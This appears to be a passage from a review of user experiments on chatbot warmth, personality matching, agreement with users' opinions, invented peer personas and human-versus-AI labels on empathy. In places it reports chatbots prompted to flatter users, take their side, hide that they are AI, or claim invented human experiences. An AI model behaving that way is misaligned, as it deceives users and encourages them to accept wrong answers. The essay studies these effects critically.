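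The warm answers were rewrites of the neutral ones. Each opened with "Amazing question!", added emotional words and emojis, and ended with a friendly offer to explore the topic further. The facts stayed the same, so any difference in how often people accepted them had to come from the style.

When the chatbot was wrong, the odds of choosing its answer were about twice as high with the warm version as with the neutral one (*p* = 0.030). At that ratio, someone who would accept a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot half the time would accept one from the warm chatbot about two-thirds of the time. The estimate is quite uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of roughly 1.1 to 3.9.

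Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth increases overreliance, or accepting wrong answers from an AI. Their result for wrong answers supports this, but warmth seems to have increased agreement with right answers by almost as much, although that increase narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.057). If both effects are real, the warm chatbot was more persuasive in general, which hurts users only when its answers are wrong and otherwise helps them. When the researchers analysed all the answers together, the effect of warmth on agreement was smaller and not significant (*p* = 0.077).

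Warmth also did not detectably reduce the number of correct answers people gave when the chatbot was wrong. Each question had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still pick another wrong one. Warmth did not detectably change whether people checked the chatbot's answers either. Checking depended mostly on the person, as 82 participants visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 did so for none.

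A second experiment, with 407 people in the UK, had different results (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026, *Personalized to Persuade*). Participants read about a fictional city that wanted new flood barriers. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, and participants decided whether to approve the budget. They then talked to GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and decided again. All versions of the chatbot used the same arguments, but the warm ones added greetings, praise and emojis. Some versions also explained the arguments in terms of the participant's work, studies or hobbies.

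Without those personal references, warmth made the chatbot less persuasive, reducing the average loss of confidence in the experts by about 7 points on a 100-point scale. With the references, the estimated effect was about 4 points in the other direction. Yazan and colleagues suggest that the emojis may have made the chatbot seem less competent, and that references to someone's hobbies may fit a friendly assistant better than a neutral one, but they didn't test either explanation. The effect of warmth without the personal references was no longer significant once they accounted for the length and readability of the answers.

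Warmth had no detectable effect on participants' decisions. Of the participants who had first approved the experts' budget, between 54% and 60% in each group rejected it after a short chat with the chatbot, whether or not the chatbot was warm. The baseline may again be part of the reason, as participants rated even the neutral versions an average of 4.49 out of 7 for warmth.

The two experiments don't directly conflict. The flood-barrier task had no correct answer, so it couldn't test whether warmth leads people to accept mistakes. The warmth in both experiments was also superficial. "Amazing question!" is cheerful but shows no understanding of the person who asked, and no participant in either experiment was seeking comfort. Someone who has just felt understood by a chatbot might trust its advice more than these results suggest, or might judge it just as critically.

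Warmth could also make the model itself less accurate. Yazan and colleagues cite a 2026 *Nature* paper by Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher as showing that training models to be warm can reduce their accuracy and increase sycophancy. Instructing a model to be warm might not have the same effects, because a prompt doesn't change the trained model. The multiple-choice experiment couldn't detect such effects, because its warm answers had the same content as the neutral ones.

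If a warm prompt did cause more errors, that effect would multiply with users' greater tendency to accept them. Suppose a neutral chatbot gets 10 answers in 100 wrong and its users accept half of those errors, and so believe five false things. If a warm version got 15 wrong and users accepted two-thirds of them, they would believe ten.

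## Experiments with users on personality and similarity to the user

Most people like a warm chatbot, but users may differ in which personalities they like. If similarity-attraction applies to chatbots, an anxious user should get on best with an anxious chatbot. Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues (2026), in *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits*, tested this in three experiments, recruiting 100 people for each. Every participant had two text conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4 or GPT-4.1, which took on a different personality each time, and then rated both. After the researchers excluded people who had barely talked to the chatbots, 89, 97 and 100 participants remained in the three experiments, respectively.

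### Turning a questionnaire into a chatbot

In a personality questionnaire, people rate how well each statement describes them. For the first two experiments, Castiello and colleagues chose the answers themselves and put them in the system prompt. The first experiment compared an anxious persona with a calm one, using 20 statements from a standard anxiety questionnaire. For example, the anxious persona almost always felt nervous and restless, and the calm one almost never did. The second experiment used 12 statements to create an extravert who loved large parties and an introvert who preferred to be alone.

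The prompts also described the model as a person chatting with a friend, and instructed it to show interest in the friend and never reveal that it was an AI. But the researchers had told participants that they would be talking to two chatbots, called Pat and Alex, and that the aim was to find out whether they would get along with each if it were a real person.

In the third experiment, each participant first completed a 44-item Big Five questionnaire. One version of the chatbot, the mirror, received the participant's own five scores, which ran from 1 to 5. The other, the inverse, received the opposite scores:

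inverse score = 6 − participant's score

Someone who scored 4.5 for agreeableness and 2 for neuroticism would talk to a mirror chatbot with the same scores and an inverse chatbot with scores of 1.5 and 4. The prompt described how each trait should sound. For example, a highly agreeable chatbot should use warm and friendly language, and a disagreeable one should be sceptical, critical or blunt.

The supplement to a preprint of the study, *Affiliation in human-AI interactions based on shared psychological traits*, contains the full prompts, and the two for the anxiety experiment seem to include a mistake. Eight of the 20 statements are reversed, so the prompts describe the calm persona as often lacking self-confidence and the anxious one as often content. GPT-4 apparently still followed the overall instruction. Its anxious version favoured words like "worry" and "nervous", and its calm version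 favoured "absolutely" and "awesome".

### Scoring affiliation

After both conversations, participants rated six statements about each chatbot from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Four were favourable: that the participant and the chatbot were similar, that the participant had enjoyed the conversation, that they would chat again and that the chatbot had understood them. The other two were that the chatbot felt different and that it felt distant. Castiello and colleagues reversed the scores for those two and averaged all six to get an affiliation score.

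Only one of the six statements, the one about feeling understood, measures part of perceived empathy, and none covers whether the chatbot seemed to care. People also tended to give all six similar ratings, and a single factor described the answers best, so the ratings for feeling understood may partly reflect a halo effect.

The form may have encouraged people to think about resemblance. They read on it that their answers would help match them with the ideal chatbot, and they saw the ratings for Pat and Alex together, which invites a direct comparison.

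### Which chatbot people preferred

In the first experiment, the calm chatbot's average affiliation score was 0.61 and the anxious chatbot's was −0.20 (*d* = 0.62). But more anxious participants rated the anxious chatbot higher (a correlation of 0.30) and were especially likely to say that it was similar to them and understood them. Ratings of the calm chatbot were not significantly correlated with participants' anxiety (−0.10).

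The average gap in favour of the calm chatbot was 0.81 points, and the correlations show only that this gap was smaller for more anxious people. They don't show that anxious people preferred the anxious chatbot. Some may have, while others may just have disliked it less than everyone else did.

In the second experiment, the extraverted chatbot scored 0.55 and the introverted one 0.36, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*d* = 0.14). Participants who were more extraverted rated the extraverted chatbot higher (a correlation of 0.28). But participants who were more introverted did not rate the introverted chatbot higher (0.02), as they should have if similarity worked in both directions. Castiello and colleagues suggest that introversion and calm are harder to convey in a short text conversation than extraversion and anxiety.

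The third experiment is the strongest test, because the researchers registered their main prediction in advance and measured personality before the conversations. Participants felt more affiliation with the mirror than with the inverse (*d* = 0.57), and were more likely to feel that it understood them. Sixty-four percent of participants gave the mirror the higher score, and the other 36% scored the inverse at least as high.

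### Similarity or pleasantness

The mirror also wrote more positive messages than the inverse (*d* = 1.0) and fewer negative ones (*d* = 0.74). Castiello and colleagues had GPT-4 classify every message as positive, negative, neutral or mixed. The prompts made this difference likely, because most people describe themselves as fairly agreeable and emotionally stable. The typical mirror was therefore instructed to sound friendly and calm, and the typical inverse to sound blunt and anxious.

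If a very agreeable participant says their manager harshly criticized their report in front of the team, a chatbot with a matching personality might answer that this sounds awful, while one with the opposite personality might ask whether the criticism was fair. The participant could prefer the first answer without noticing any resemblance to themselves. Instructing a chatbot to be warm also makes it seem more empathic, even without matching its personality to the user's.

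The differences between participants also suggest that a persona's pleasantness affected preferences. Agreeable people had the strongest preference for their mirror persona, and in a simplified version of the analysis, extraverted people also preferred theirs more. Similarity alone would predict an equally strong preference among agreeable and disagreeable people. Pleasantness predicts the difference, because an agreeable person's mirror is friendly, while a disagreeable person's mirror is blunt and their inverse is friendly.

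Castiello and colleagues also predicted, correctly, that people would prefer the mirror more strongly when the two versions were further apart. They measured the distance by squaring the difference on each trait and adding up the results. With scores centred on zero, the inverse of a score *m* is −*m*, so each difference is 2*m* and the distance is

distance = 4 × (sum of the squared scores)

A participant with scores of 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 would have a distance of 4 × 10 = 40, while someone at the midpoint on every trait would have a distance of zero and talk to the same personality twice. The result fits the similarity explanation but can't rule out the other one, because the more agreeable a participant is, the greater the distance and the ruder the inverse personality. The effect was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.045).

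Pleasantness alone does not explain the second experiment, however. This table compares the chatbot with more positive messages in each experiment with its counterpart.

| Comparison | More positive messages (*d*) | Fewer negative messages (*d*) | Higher affiliation (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm and anxious | 2.93 | 1.58 | 0.62 |
| Extraverted and introverted | 1.61 | 0.36 | 0.14 (not significant) |
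| Mirror and inverse | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.57 |

The extraverted chatbot was far more positive than the introverted one, which was told in its prompt that it almost never radiated joy or had a lot of fun. If people simply preferred the more positive chatbot, they should have preferred the extravert by a wide margin, and by more than they preferred the mirror. The pleasantness explanation could still hold if people mind negativity more than they enjoy positivity, because the introverted chatbot was mostly neutral instead of negative, so people had little to dislike. Preferences do follow the second column better than the first, but three experiments are too few to establish a pattern.

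Neither version of the explanation accounts for the anxious participants' weaker preference for the calm chatbot. Everyone found the calm chatbot more pleasant, so a general preference for pleasant company would affect anxious and calm people equally. Something about the participants must explain the difference. Similarity to the chatbot is the obvious candidate, but anxious people might also mind a gloomy chatbot less, or welcome a chance to talk about their own worries.

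In the first two experiments, participants described their own personality after the conversations, so another possibility is that getting on well with an anxious chatbot made some people more willing to describe themselves as anxious. The third experiment avoided this problem and weakly suggests that similarity matters. Neurotic people leaned slightly, though not significantly, towards their mirror. If only pleasantness mattered, they should have leaned towards their inverse, which sounded calm.

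A simple addition to the third experiment could separate the two explanations. Each mirror would also talk to a stranger whose personality differs from the participant's. If the participant liked the mirror more than the stranger did, the match would matter, but if both liked it equally, its appeal would come from being pleasant in general. Researchers could also use the public data to check whether people still preferred the mirror when it was no more positive than the inverse.

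If pleasantness matters rather than similarity, developers can make every chatbot agreeable without asking users to complete a questionnaire. Strict mirroring would give disagreeable users a blunt chatbot and anxious users an anxious one, which might not be good for them. In the first experiment, people wrote more negative messages to the anxious chatbot than to the calm one, and this difference was larger for more anxious participants. Castiello and colleagues treat this mirroring of tone as a sign of affiliation, but people overall felt less affiliation with the anxious chatbot. The negative messages could equally be a sign that the anxious chatbot steered the conversation towards problems. In the sample conversation in its prompt, the human comforts the chatbot, which is the opposite of what someone who needs support should get.

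In a blog post about the study, *People Affiliate more with AI that Resemble to Themselves*, the researchers suggest that mirroring a user's psychology could increase perceived care, empathy and trust, perhaps in healthcare. The experiments don't test this, because no participants came to the chatbots for help, and the chatbots weren't compared with an ordinary assistant. An agreeable default assistant might have done as well as the mirroring chatbots. OneReach.ai, which sells conversational AI tools, supported the work with a fellowship and its software, and one of the researchers is affiliated with the company.

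### Extraverts, introverts and shared opinions

A larger experiment found no benefit from matching extraversion. For *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch had 1,000 UK adults each spend three to five minutes with GPT-5 discussing a controversial question, such as whether the rich should pay more tax. The researchers prompted the model to be either extraverted or introverted and to argue for one side. They had already measured each participant's extraversion and opinion on the question.

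On a five-point scale, participants rated the extraverted model's warmth at 3.42 and the introverted model's at 3.03. Introverts and extraverts found the extraverted model equally warm. Unexpectedly, introverts found the introverted model less warm than extraverts did. Each extra point of self-reported extraversion, also on a five-point scale, was associated with a warmth rating about 0.26 points higher for the introverted model. (The paper labels such figures *r*, but the ones that also appear in its regression tables are slopes, not correlations.) Ratings of trust, competence and satisfaction followed the same pattern.

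Eder and colleagues suggest that introverts struggled to keep a conversation going with a model that held back, while extraverts could carry it themselves. This could also explain why the introverted chatbot in Castiello and colleagues' experiment did not put introverts off, since it was prompted to show interest and keep the conversation going.

Extraverts rated the extraverted chatbot more highly than introverts did in the smaller experiment, and the introverted chatbot more highly in the larger one. Similarity-attraction would predict that introverts rate the introverted chatbot more highly than extraverts do, but neither experiment found this. Extraverts may enjoy talking to chatbots more, or give more generous ratings, and the details of the task may determine which chatbot's ratings this raises.

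Older research on matching is just as inconsistent. Rahman and Desai (2025), in *Vibe Check*, review experiments in which people preferred a computer with a personality like their own, others in which they preferred a complementary one, and a test of a health assistant in which matching made no difference. In their own experiment, 150 people planned a trip with a chatbot that expressed all five Big Five traits at a low, medium or high level. The medium chatbot got the best ratings overall, though its lead over the high one was significant only for intelligence and likeability. People also rated the chatbot higher when its personality was closer to their own.

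The second finding also has a confound. People's scores on personality questionnaires are usually closer to the middle than to the extremes, so the medium chatbot was a good match for many participants. If they liked it because it was neither dull nor over the top, similarity would go with high ratings even if nobody cared about it. A fair test has to compare well-matched and poorly matched people who used the same chatbot. The study also didn't measure perceived empathy.

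Shared opinions had a clearer effect than shared personality. Participants in the experiment by Eder and colleagues found the model warmer, more competent and more trustworthy when it argued for their own side. The standardized effect on trust was 0.22 for matching opinions and −0.07 for matching personalities, so a matching personality reduced trust very slightly, if anything.

It is also hard to separate the effect of shared opinions from that of pleasantness. In one of the published conversations, the chatbot shares the participant's view on hate speech and begins replies with phrases such as "Exactly!" and "I'm with you!". In another, the chatbot disagrees and answers every message with an objection. The first chatbot was also the extraverted one, which accounts for some of its enthusiasm. People may like a chatbot that thinks as they do, or they may just enjoy being told they are right.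 The person with the awful manager might find a chatbot that takes their side more understanding than one that shares their personality, even if the manager was partly right.

### Whose empathy the charity experiment measured

*The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 360 people in the UK and the EU talked for three minutes to a GPT-4o chatbot that was collecting donations for an invented wildlife charity. The chatbot was optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and rational or emotional, which made eight personalities. "Situational empathy" did not differ significantly between them.

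But the questions were about the participants' own empathy. People rated statements about, for example, feeling sorry for the animals and being able to take the charity's perspective. None of the statements was about whether the chatbot had shown empathy towards them, so the experiment didn't measure perceived empathy. The researchers couldn't detect an effect of the chatbot's personality on how sorry people felt for displaced animals.

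The questionnaire's trust section comes closer to measuring perceived empathy. It includes three statements on benevolence, among them that the chatbot would act in the participant's best interest and was interested in understanding their needs. Submissive chatbots scored 0.21 points higher on benevolence than authoritative ones on a five-point scale, a borderline result (*p* = 0.05). Emotional and rational chatbots did not differ significantly on benevolence.

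That is striking given how emotional some of the chatbots were supposed to be. One prompt told the model to sob when it talked about dead animals. But this grief was for the animals, and a chatbot can express it without showing any interest in the user. Emotional language probably has to respond to the user's own situation to seem like empathy for them.

The personalities did affect other judgements. Participants trusted pessimistic chatbots 0.22 points less than optimistic ones and rated their competence 0.37 points lower. They also felt worse after talking to a pessimistic chatbot, by about 1.9 points on a nine-point scale. The experiment could therefore detect effects of personality, at least for the optimistic and pessimistic versions, so a direct question about the chatbot's empathy would have been worth adding.

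### Why some personalities make no difference

A personality can't change ratings if users don't notice it. Genç and colleagues asked another 193 people to identify the chatbot's traits after a conversation. They recognised optimism or pessimism 89% of the time, and emotional or rational reasoning 74% of the time, but authority or submissiveness only 59% of the time. When the chatbot was both submissive and optimistic, fewer than a quarter recognised it as submissive. Perhaps a cheerful chatbot sounds confident even when it is prompted to be submissive. The comparison of authoritative and submissive chatbots was therefore partly between personalities that people couldn't tell apart.

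Users may also notice a chatbot's personality even if it barely changes how the chatbot treats them. In the experiment by Castiello and colleagues, the extraverted chatbot talked about adventures and climbing and the introverted one about reading and quiet, but either could take an interest in the user. Agreeableness, however, affects whether the chatbot responds to the user kindly or bluntly. This may be why a polite chatbot did so much better than a snarky one in the word-guessing test by Becker and colleagues, while extraversion on its own had no clear overall effect on affiliation.

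An experiment from before modern language models shows that a chatbot's style can be obvious to users without affecting their relationship with it. *The Effects of Health Care Chatbot Personas With Different Social Roles* (Nißen, Rüegger and colleagues, 2022) reports the experiment, which tested four versions of a health coaching chatbot on 251 German speakers in 2017. One version represented a university institute, one was an expert called Dr. Change, one was a peer called Milo or Mila who had supposedly completed the same programme, and one imitated the user's own inner voice. The researchers wrote all the chatbot's lines, and users replied by choosing from fixed answers.

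The peer and the inner voice used emojis, made jokes, talked about themselves and addressed users with the informal German "du". Participants noticed these differences. The researchers had also written more emotional empathy into these two versions, but participants noticed no significant difference in empathy between the four versions. Among the 202 people randomly assigned a version, the chatbot's role had no significant overall effect on how close they felt to it, their bond with it or whether they intended to use it.

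Since participants didn't notice the empathy in the scripts, the experiment mostly tested jokes, emojis and forms of address. It is therefore weak evidence that a noticeable difference in empathy wouldn't strengthen the bond. With about 50 people per version, it could also have missed small effects. A scripted chatbot can't respond to the details of someone's life, so its empathy may sound generic in any role.

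Responses also differed by age, which the overall result does not show. People aged 40 or over reported a stronger bond with the inner-voice chatbot than younger people did, by 1.19 points. Younger people felt a stronger bond with the university's chatbot than with the inner voice, by 1.02 points. Nißen and colleagues offer the untested explanation that older people may have more faith in their own experience and so take more readily to a chatbot that speaks as part of themselves.

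If people differ this much, letting them choose a personality might work better than matching them to one by questionnaire. Nißen and colleagues let 49 participants choose their version, and 29 chose the peer. Their average score for their bond with it was 5.28, compared with 4.54 among people randomly assigned the peer (*d* of about 0.7). In *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), participants adjusted a chatbot's traits with sliders, and over half described it as emotionally attuned, approachable and trustworthy.

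The sliders study quotes people's impressions but doesn't compare them with those of people who had no sliders. The comparison in the health study is unfair because people who chose the peer presumably liked the idea of one, whereas the randomly assigned group included people who would have preferred Dr. Change. Researchers could test whether giving people their choice helps by asking everyone which version they want and then giving it to a random half of them.

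## Experiments with users on claimed shared experience and on knowing the source is AI

A chatbot can also resemble its user by claiming to have had the same problem. *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (Oh, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested this with people who had worries about work. The system identified each person's worry and created a character who had faced and overcome the same one. GPT-4o then played that character for the rest of the conversation.

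### Inventing a peer for each user

The system works in five steps:

1. GPT-4o asks about the user's worry and background. Its prompt tells it to show interest but not to offer advice or emotional support.
2. After every two turns, another prompt checks whether the user has revealed at least three relevant facts, such as their education, goals or feelings. If not, the questions continue.
3. The model lists what it knows about the user and what it doesn't, then writes five characters based only on the known facts. All five share the user's main worry but differ in details such as age or profession. Each has a background and a story about overcoming the problem.
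4. The user reads the five backgrounds and picks a character.
5. A new prompt gives GPT-4o the chosen character and tells it to speak and act as that person throughout.

In the paper's worked example, a 27-year-old computer science graduate feels behind their friends and is interested in AI research. The matching character is a 26-year-old computer science graduate who couldn't get a research job at first. The character reproduced published papers, blogged about it, contacted researchers and got a junior position at a startup.

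Oh and colleagues recruited 210 people in the US and randomly assigned 70 to each of three chatbots. The first was GPT-4o with no persona. The second also had no persona, but the researchers prompted it to share an occasional preference, feeling or small experience of its own. For example, it told someone heading for medical school that it admired cardiology. The third played the tailored character. After the researchers removed people who failed an attention check or went off topic, 170 participants remained, with 54, 59 and 57 in the three groups.

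Participants then rated their agreement with statements on a scale from 1 to 7. The first six statements in this table measure rapport, and the last three come from a longer list about the user's experience.

| Statement | No persona | Generic disclosure | Tailored persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is very relevant to me | 4.19 | 4.24 | 5.75 |
| I feel a bond with the agent | 2.89 | 3.25 | 4.26 |
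| The agent has a personal interest in me | 3.02 | 3.41 | 4.25 |
| I think about my relationship with the agent | 2.76 | 2.92 | 3.88 |
| I enjoyed the interaction | 4.70 | 4.76 | 5.54 |
| I felt comfortable | 5.41 | 5.58 | 5.61 |
| The conversation was engaging | 4.57 | 4.92 | 5.56 |
| I would like to continue next time | 4.15 | 4.03 | 4.82 |
| The conversation felt natural | 4.76 | 4.66 | 5.05 |

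Generic disclosure raised the average score across the six rapport statements from 3.83 to 4.03, while the tailored persona raised it to 4.88. Even so, the average rating for feeling a bond was only just above the midpoint.

The statistical tests were one-sided, checking only whether ratings rose from no persona to generic disclosure to tailored persona, so they couldn't have detected harm from either kind of disclosure. This has little effect on the main result, because doubling the *p*-values, which roughly converts them to two-sided tests, would still leave five of the six rapport trends significant (all except comfort). Of the seven statements about user experience, only the one about engagement passed the corrected trend test.

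A trend test can also be significant because only the last group differs. Oh and colleagues describe a graded pattern, but generic disclosure differed only slightly from no persona on every measure, and it scored slightly lower on some of the user-experience statements.

### Explanations other than shared experience

Only the third group chose its partner. Picking one of five profiles could make a chatbot seem more relevant regardless of what it wrote, and the tailored persona had its largest advantage in relevance. In the health-coaching experiment by Nißen and colleagues, people who chose the peer chatbot also reported a stronger bond with it than people who were assigned it at random. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that the choice may have inflated their result. Researchers could measure this effect by giving half of the persona group a random character from their five.

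The characters also gave advice. In one reply, GPT-4o wrote that it had made its work more visible to senior managers and then won a promotion. This claim about its past is also a specific suggestion for someone who feels overlooked. The generic prompt didn't ask for anything related to the user's worry, so the experiment can't separate the effect of "I've been through this" from the effect of "here is something that worked". Giving another group the same stories about a third person could have helped separate them.

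A language model graded how well each chosen character fitted its user. Users with better-fitting characters tended to feel more of a bond (a correlation of 0.36), but the grade for matching the user's worry had only a weak, non-significant correlation with the bond (0.20). This isn't strong evidence against an effect of shared experience, because nearly every character got close to full marks for matching the worry, and a correlation is hard to detect when grades vary so little.

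### More rapport with less expressed empathy

Oh and colleagues measured rapport, but didn't ask participants whether the chatbot understood or cared about their feelings. They also had GPT-4o score every message for expressed empathy, from 0 to 3. The tailored persona had the best rapport scores but the lowest average empathy score, at 0.69, compared with 0.93 for no persona and 1.49 for generic disclosure.

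When a user had just revealed something personal, 90.3% of the tailored persona's replies contained at least some empathy, compared with 90.8% for the chatbot with no persona and 99.3% for the generic one. After less personal messages, the figures were 53.9%, 63.1% and 93.6%. Oh and colleagues emphasise that the tailored persona's empathy rose the most in response to personal messages, but that is because it started from the lowest level.

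They also report that users opened up in return. With the tailored persona, 62% of users' messages were personal after the chatbot had revealed something personal, compared with 25% otherwise. Yet over the whole conversation, users revealed slightly less to the tailored persona (0.78 on a scale from 0 to 3) than to the chatbot with no persona (0.90) or the generic one (1.11). Both sides may have been personal while discussing the worry and practical while discussing what to do about it, which would produce the difference between 62% and 25% even if neither side influenced the other.

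However, the empathy scores may not reflect how understood users felt. GPT-4o judged each message on its own and gave marks for acknowledging the other person's feelings or situation. A story about being passed over for promotion can make someone feel understood without mentioning their feelings. One more item on the questionnaire could have asked users whether the stories had this effect.

Participants' beliefs about the speaker also matter. The consent form told them they would discuss personal concerns with "a chatbot", and the questionnaire called it a "virtual agent". The paper doesn't mention telling them that the system had invented the character's past. Many probably worked it out, since a chatbot can't win a promotion, but some may have assumed the story came from a real person. If most realised it was fiction, the result is more interesting, because it would mean that a claim of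 shared experience can help even when people don't take it literally.

### Other chatbots that talk about themselves

Earlier experiments suggest that self-disclosure helps little on its own. Meng and Dai (2021), in *Emotional Support from AI Chatbots*, had people discuss something stressful with a chatbot or a human partner. The partner offered emotional support, talked about itself, did both or did neither. Self-disclosure strengthened the effect of emotional support on people's worry. But a chatbot that only talked about itself reduced stress less than one that didn't respond to the person's stress at all, perhaps because people felt ignored.

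In *Dialoging Resonance* (2021), a chatbot shared facts, opinions or feelings while recommending films. People felt closer to it when it shared feelings than when it shared facts. However, one user was surprised when the chatbot wrote during the pandemic that it had also been stuck at home.

Jang, Lee and Song (2026), in *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?*, tested the claim of personal experience more directly. Their 193 participants, all students in South Korea, had a scripted session with an AI counsellor called Cure. In one version, Cure gave factual information about problems such as academic stress. In another, it described a hurtful experience as one that a person had told it about in its counselling work. In the third, it claimed the same experience as its own. Cure's picture was a faceless robotic device for some participants and a photograph of a woman for others.

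When the counsellor, Cure, had a robotic picture, students felt closest to it if it passed on someone else's experience. Intimacy on a seven-point scale was 3.25 when Cure gave plain facts and 4.21 when it told someone else's story, but fell when it claimed the experience as its own. With the photograph, ratings generally rose as the disclosure became more personal. Students didn't find the personal version significantly more inappropriate with either picture.

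With the robotic picture, the second-hand story did better. This is encouraging for developers who would rather not have a chatbot claim a human past, since most chatbots look more like a machine than a counsellor. But the researchers had removed 21 of the 52 participants from that group because an unusual number of responses had arrived in a short period and differed from the rest. Excluding suspicious data is sensible, but it leaves the study's most interesting result based on 31 people. The study was also not preregistered.

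The second-hand story was also invented, since no client had ever told Cure anything. It resembles the borrowed authority that Goel and colleagues found in replies to caregivers. A real story from a consenting person might work just as well, but this experiment didn't test one.

### Invented students who make friends

Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, used what amounts to a persona prompt. They had PaLM 2, an older Google model, invent six 25-year-old students and answer a series of questions as each of them. The questions came from an exercise that helps strangers become close, as in the experiment by Telari and colleagues. Real students answered the same questions in a laboratory. In the main experiments, 492 people exchanged answers with either an invented student or a real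 one for about 15 minutes.

After emotional questions, participants who believed their partner was human felt closer to the invented students than to the real ones. The researchers attribute this to self-disclosure, because the invented students used more words about themselves, their feelings and their relationships. Participants who believed they were talking to an AI felt less close and wrote shorter answers, but they still developed some closeness.

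The comparison was somewhat unfair to the humans. The researchers had asked the real students to answer each question within 90 seconds, to encourage short, spontaneous replies, and used the answers of only six of them. A language model can produce a polished paragraph about a childhood friendship in a few seconds. Its advantage over the students may therefore be due more to the time pressure they were typing under than to any difference in how well they and the model can write about friendship.

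The effect of the label doesn't have this problem, because participants read the same answers under both labels. It suggests that invented autobiographies lose some, but not all, of their effect when people know that an AI wrote them. This fits the results of Oh and colleagues.

### The same words under different labels

Several experiments distinguish between who wrote a reply and who readers believe wrote it. They show how much perceived empathy depends on believing that a person wrote the reply, but none of them varies whether the reply claims a shared experience.

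*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* (Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall, 2025) used 65 medical questions from a Reddit forum, each with one reply from a doctor and one from ChatGPT. Participants read one question and one reply, imagined being the patient, and rated the reply's empathy from 1 to 5. The researchers told each participant, at random, that either a doctor or a chatbot had written the reply.

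| True author | Readers believed it was a doctor | Readers believed it was a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Doctor | 2.58 | 2.33 |

ChatGPT's replies scored about 1.0 point higher than the doctors' replies, whichever label they had. Believing that a doctor wrote the reply added about 0.3 points. There was no significant interaction, so the label seemed to matter about equally for both sets of replies. ChatGPT's replies still scored 0.72 points higher than the doctors' when readers knew the true source of each.

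Part of the reason is that these doctors were answering strangers on a public forum, and their replies often sounded hurried. On a three-point scale, trained coders rated the doctors' replies 2.42 for seeming rushed, compared with 1.11 for ChatGPT's. The gap would presumably be smaller for a doctor with time to write.

The exclusions are a bigger concern. Ruben and colleagues recruited 2,484 people but analysed only the 1,454 who passed every check, including one on whether they remembered the stated author. Of those, 978 had read that the author was a doctor and 476 that it was a chatbot. If the groups started out equal in size, the analysis kept about 79% of the doctor group and 38% of the chatbot group. The people who remained in the chatbot group may have been unusually attentive to the label or unusually willing to believe it, so the 0.3 points may not apply to everyone.

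An earlier study, *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024), tested the same set of medical advice under different labels. Readers found the advice more empathic when they thought a human had written it than when they thought an AI had (*d* = 0.27). They found it no more empathic when the label credited a human and an AI together than when it credited an AI alone.

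### Readers' beliefs about shared feelings

*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) reports experiments in which participants read advice to a friend facing a possible breakup, written by people or by GPT-4. They rated from 1 to 5 whether the author seemed to recognise the friend's feelings, seemed motivated to respond empathetically, and "seems to experience similar emotions or situations". The last question, used to measure emotional empathy, comes especially close to measuring perceived shared experience.

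In the first experiment, with 641 participants in the analysis, labeling the advice as written by a person or an AI had no significant effect on any rating. But another 288 people had failed to recall their instructions, which included the label. In the second experiment, the researchers repeated the label on every page and added a picture of a person or a robot. The 500 participants rated emotional empathy at 3.41 when they thought a person had written the advice and 3.08 when they thought an AI had. They also rated the overall quality of the supposedly human advice higher.

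GPT-4's advice scored higher than the human advice for recognising feelings and for motivation under both labels, but not for emotional empathy. So a language model's words can convey understanding to a reader who knows their source. But the impression that the author has felt something similar, which the claim "I've been there" relies on, seems to depend more on believing the author is human.

Festor and colleagues conclude that evidence for a bias against AI-labelled text is limited. That conclusion depends partly on their strict significance threshold of *p* < 0.01. At the more usual 0.05, three more label effects would have been significant, including those on recognising feelings and on motivation in the second experiment. In the first experiment, all eight averages were 0.04 to 0.22 points lower with the AI label than with the human one, which suggests a small penalty.

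The choice of texts may have made the penalty smaller than usual. The researchers used the 50 human and 50 GPT-4 texts that had sounded most human to earlier readers, and all of the texts had been written to sound human. When advice sounds like a friend's, readers may forget or doubt a label that says it came from an AI.

### Choosing people while preferring the AI's words

In everyday life, people usually know whether they are turning to a person or a chatbot, and can choose between them. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, gave people that choice in four studies with 691 participants. In the first three, participants imagined situations such as learning that their father had died before they could tell him how much they cared. Each time, they chose a card from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI" and received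 a real reply from that source.

Participants chose the human deck between 57% and 62% of the time, but they rated the AI's replies as more empathic and felt more comforted and validated by them. In the second study, the AI's replies were rated 0.83 points higher for empathy on a seven-point scale. In the third, where many of the human replies came from trained crisis responders or had been picked for their quality, the difference was 0.18 points.

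In the fourth study, participants described six situations from their own lives for which they would like an empathetic reply, and chose a human or an AI to reply to each. The researchers then obtained replies to one situation of each kind. Participants again chose humans more often (58%) but rated the AI's replies higher, by 0.26 points. About a quarter of participants chose the AI for most of their situations.

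Wenger and colleagues call this the AI empathy choice paradox. The design of the studies may explain some of it. Participants rated replies only from the source they had chosen, so the human and AI replies in the fourth study responded to different situations. If people kept their most painful problems for a human, the human had a harder task. Participants also chose a source before seeing each reply and rated the reply afterwards.

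People can also reasonably prefer a source for something other than the quality of its words. A clumsy message from a friend shows that the friend spent time on it, and Wenger and colleagues tested whether such effort matters. Replies that seemed to have taken more effort also seemed more empathic, particularly when a human had written them. Surprisingly, participants thought the AI had put in more effort than the humans. They may have been judging how much effort a person would have needed to write the reply.

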